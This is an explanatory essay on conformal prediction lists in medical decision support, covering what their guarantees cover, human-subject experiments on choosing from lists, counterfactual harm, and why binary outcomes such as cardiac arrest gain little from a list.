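The guarantee is an average over patients like the held-out ones. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose 95% list contains diseases B and D, and interprets this as a 95% probability that she has one of them. That reading is natural but too strong for any one patient. If the lists contain the true answer for 94% of 900 easy patients and 54% of 100 hard patients, the average is 90% and a 90% guarantee holds, but a doctor who relied on it for a hard patient would be badly misled.

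*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) found a similar problem with real images when it tested a standard version of the method on 17,778 medical scans. The method met its overall target, but it gave only ten scans a list of two or more answers, and the lists for ambiguous scans included the correct answer too rarely. Lists with one answer are often more accurate than the rest, but they have no guarantee of their own either, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out.

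The guarantee also averages over the held-out cases that a hospital might pick. If many hospitals each used nine cases and an 80% target, about one in five would get a cut-off that kept the true answer on the list for fewer than 70% of their patients. With 999 cases each, nearly all would be between 77% and 83%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the usual guarantee holds for any number of held-out cases, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use too few.

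The guarantee doesn't cover a new hospital with different patients or scanners until the hospital calculates a cut-off from its own cases. This requires knowing the true answers for those cases, so the method can't produce trustworthy lists for coma patients whose doctors withdrew life support.

### Making people choose from the list

In the strict version, people's accuracy is the share of lists that contain the true answer, multiplied by how often people pick it when it is there. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people recruited online. They made 194,407 judgments about 1,200 distorted photographs, choosing among 16 categories such as chair, truck, dog and bird. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone 84.8%.

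Those two figures are the ends of the trade-off. The middle rows of this table use made-up numbers:

| Average length of list | True answer on the list | People pick it when it is there | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the classifier decides) | 84.8% | 100% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 95% | 93% | 88% |
| 4 | 99% | 84% | 83% |
| 16 (people decide alone) | 100% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

In the experiment, too, people using the best strict lists were more accurate than people alone or the classifier alone. The researchers plot accuracy with lists as a curve that stays below 90%, so the gain over the classifier was at most a few percentage points.

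To find the best length without testing every setting on many people, they assumed that shortening a list never makes the choice harder, as long as the correct answer stays on it. For example, someone who correctly picks "truck" from a list of four would also have picked it from a list of three that included it. One answer therefore shows what would have happened under many other settings. With 120 held-out images, there are up to 120 settings to compare, and about seven answers are enough to learn something about all of them.

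In the lenient version, people could also choose "Other" and give an answer that was not on the list. They did worse with this option across all the competitive settings. They sometimes got the right answer when the list had left it out, but more often they rejected a list that contained it and got the answer wrong.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found that optional lists can still help. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks, with either no help, a fixed list of three answers, or a conformal list that contained the right answer as often as the fixed list did. The tasks were to name objects photographed from odd angles, identify emotions in online comments, and classify names in sentences. Conformal lists beat both alternatives in all three tasks, probably because they were shorter on average and their length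 indicated the model's uncertainty.

The model alone still did better than people with lists in two of the tasks. In the task with comments, people scored 59.1% and the model 67.2%. Forcing people to choose from the list would have made little difference, because only about 8% of their answers were not on it. Even if all of those had become correct, people would only have matched the model. Forcing people to use a list does little when they choose poorly among the answers on it.

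*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared conformal lists with two other displays, the model's top answer and its top ten. Both of those displays included the model's probabilities, according to *conformal prediction and people* (2024), an account by one of the researchers. On easy images, the conformal lists were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the lists were short, though the ordinary guarantee doesn't extend to such images.

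Probabilities contain information that a list leaves out. A doctor who would treat heart failure only at a probability above 40% knows not to treat it when she sees "31%". If she sees the 80% list from the breathlessness example, "pneumonia, heart failure", she knows only that the model's probability for heart failure is at least 25%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the related point that theory doesn't settle how a person should best use a conformal list.

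A list can help people more if it leaves out the most likely answer. De Toni and colleagues describe a case with three possible answers, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. People often confuse the first with the other two, but never confuse the second with the third. Given all three, they are right 49% of the time. Given only the second and third, they are right whenever the truth is one of those, which is 60% of the time. A conformal list can't do this because it always adds answers in order of probability. De Toni and colleagues built a method that can skip answers further down the order, but it always keeps the most likely one, so it would not find this list. Keeping that answer is probably better, because if a hospital hid the most probable diagnosis from its doctors, they would misdiagnose every patient who had it.

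### When the list takes away a right answer

Ordinary strict lists do the same thing on a smaller scale. Counterfactual harm occurs when a person who would have been right alone is wrong because of the list. Suppose strict lists raise the number of correct diagnoses from 760 to 880 in 1,000. They may have corrected 150 mistakes and caused 30 new ones, but the totals show only the net gain of 120.

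In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a way to limit this harm before anyone uses the system. They again assume that shortening a list never makes choosing harder if the list still contains the right answer. Under this assumption, a list can harm someone only by leaving out the right answer when the person would have chosen it without the list. A hospital can count how often this would happen using only past cases with known answers and the judgments that people made on them without help.

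The hospital first chooses a limit, such as 5%. It then starts with very short lists and lengthens them until

(harmed cases + 1) / (all cases + 1) ≤ limit

With 199 past cases, a 5% limit allows nine harmed cases and a 1% limit allows one. The extra 1 in the formula makes the limit hold on average for new cases.

On the distorted photographs, every setting that ever shortened the list caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded the 1% limit. A designer therefore has to choose between the highest accuracy and a strict limit on harm.

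The assumption may also be wrong. A doctor who would have said "pneumonia" may change her mind on seeing "heart failure" listed beside it. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because they can't observe the same judgment both with and without the list. Straitouri and colleagues also offer a version that assumes only that shorter lists help on average. This version can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm, and the range is often wide.

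It is debatable whether harm should count for more than a missed chance to help. In the example, a hospital that rejected the lists to protect 30 patients would leave 150 others with a wrong diagnosis. But a doctor who knew the right answer and could not enter it would have good reason to object, and the limit does not distinguish a harmless mix-up from a fatal one. In practice, a hospital would almost certainly let doctors override the list, which is the lenient version that did worse in the experiment.

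*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) suggests having people and software build the list together, under a rule meant to prevent counterfactual harm. In its tests, the joint lists were better than those either produced alone.

### Lists in front of doctors

The most relevant medical experiment used a different kind of list. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and scans. Some had no help, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. One format was a list that always had five diagnoses, likeliest first, each with a brief justification. The list wasn't guaranteed to include the correct diagnosis, and the radiologists could give an answer that wasn't on it.

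| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no help, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often they gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% (first diagnosis) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

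The radiologists who saw a list followed a wrong first answer far more often than those who saw only one answer. This seems to be the opposite of the benefit that *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) suggests, where a list could stop a doctor from fixing on one answer. The order of the list may be the reason. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately didn't tell people which answer the model ranked first.

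The list was also at a disadvantage because its first diagnosis was wrong more often than the single diagnoses were. In cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists with the list scored 96% and those with step-by-step reasoning 94%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against ranked lists with a poor first answer than against lists in general.

Straitouri and colleagues cite an older, more encouraging study of a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions from photographs and patient history. The tool improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

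Other medical studies have mostly tested the lists themselves, not whether they help the people using them. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal lists for cervical cells with the answers that several experts considered possible. The lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones, which could lead a doctor to pursue a diagnosis that no expert would consider.

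Some mistakes are much worse than others, so *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds lists that limit severe errors in what doctors do next. Its method could certify a 5% limit on these errors in two of three imaging tests. It could not certify a 1% limit in any of them, because there were too few severe cases to do so even with no errors.

### From photographs to patients

The best evidence that strict lists help people do better than either they or the model would alone comes from tasks very unlike clinical work. Members of the public sorted photographs into 16 familiar categories. Every photograph had one correct answer, which was always among the 16, and all mistakes counted equally. A patient can have two illnesses at once, or one that the model wasn't trained to recognise and so can't list. A doctor can also order another test, whereas the participants had to answer from one picture.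 Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with experts such as doctors, and note that their own study cost £7,150 even without experts.

A newer experiment involves a series of decisions, which is a little closer to treating a patient. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a wildfire on a map of 100 squares. At each turn, an AI scored the burning squares, and players could put out only those with scores close to the best. With the best setting, they did about 30% better than people playing freely and 2% better than the AI alone. The researchers call it a toy task, and a 2% gain over the AI might not justify paying a person. But the experiment shows that restricting choices can work when each decision affects the next.

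It may also be better to show help only in some cases. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) trained software to estimate how much information would reduce a person's errors in each case, and to show it only where the expected benefit was large enough. In two experiments, this did as well as or better than letting people choose when to see it. People seemed to follow advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it. The Swedish dispatchers fit this pattern, since they pressed a button for their recommendation and usually followed it.

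### Why cardiac arrest gains little from a list

When the outcome is yes-or-no, the list can hardly be shortened. For cardiac arrest, it can contain "arrest", "no arrest" or both (or, with some settings, nothing). In the strict version, the person has no choice when the list has one answer and gets no help when it has both, so the design becomes a form of deferral.

A list with both answers at least shows that the data are inconclusive. The multiple sclerosis study *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* sorts its predictions by whether they contain one label, several or none. The lung cancer study *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* recommends closer monitoring or more tests, rather than a change of treatment, when a patient's list contains both answers.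 This advice is useful, but a probability near the middle of the range could prompt the same response.

The guarantee is almost useless when the outcome is rare. At Inha, software that listed only "no arrest" for every admission would be right 99.8% of the time, so it would meet a 95% target while missing all 70 arrests. The hospital could set a separate target for patients who go on to have an arrest, but that is the same as choosing an alert threshold by its sensitivity.

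A short list is more useful when the question has many possible answers. For example, the VITAL-MD protocol has 15 reasons for acting on a ward alert. Software that narrowed these to three could save a doctor time, if the hospital had enough past patients with a known cause to set the cut-off.
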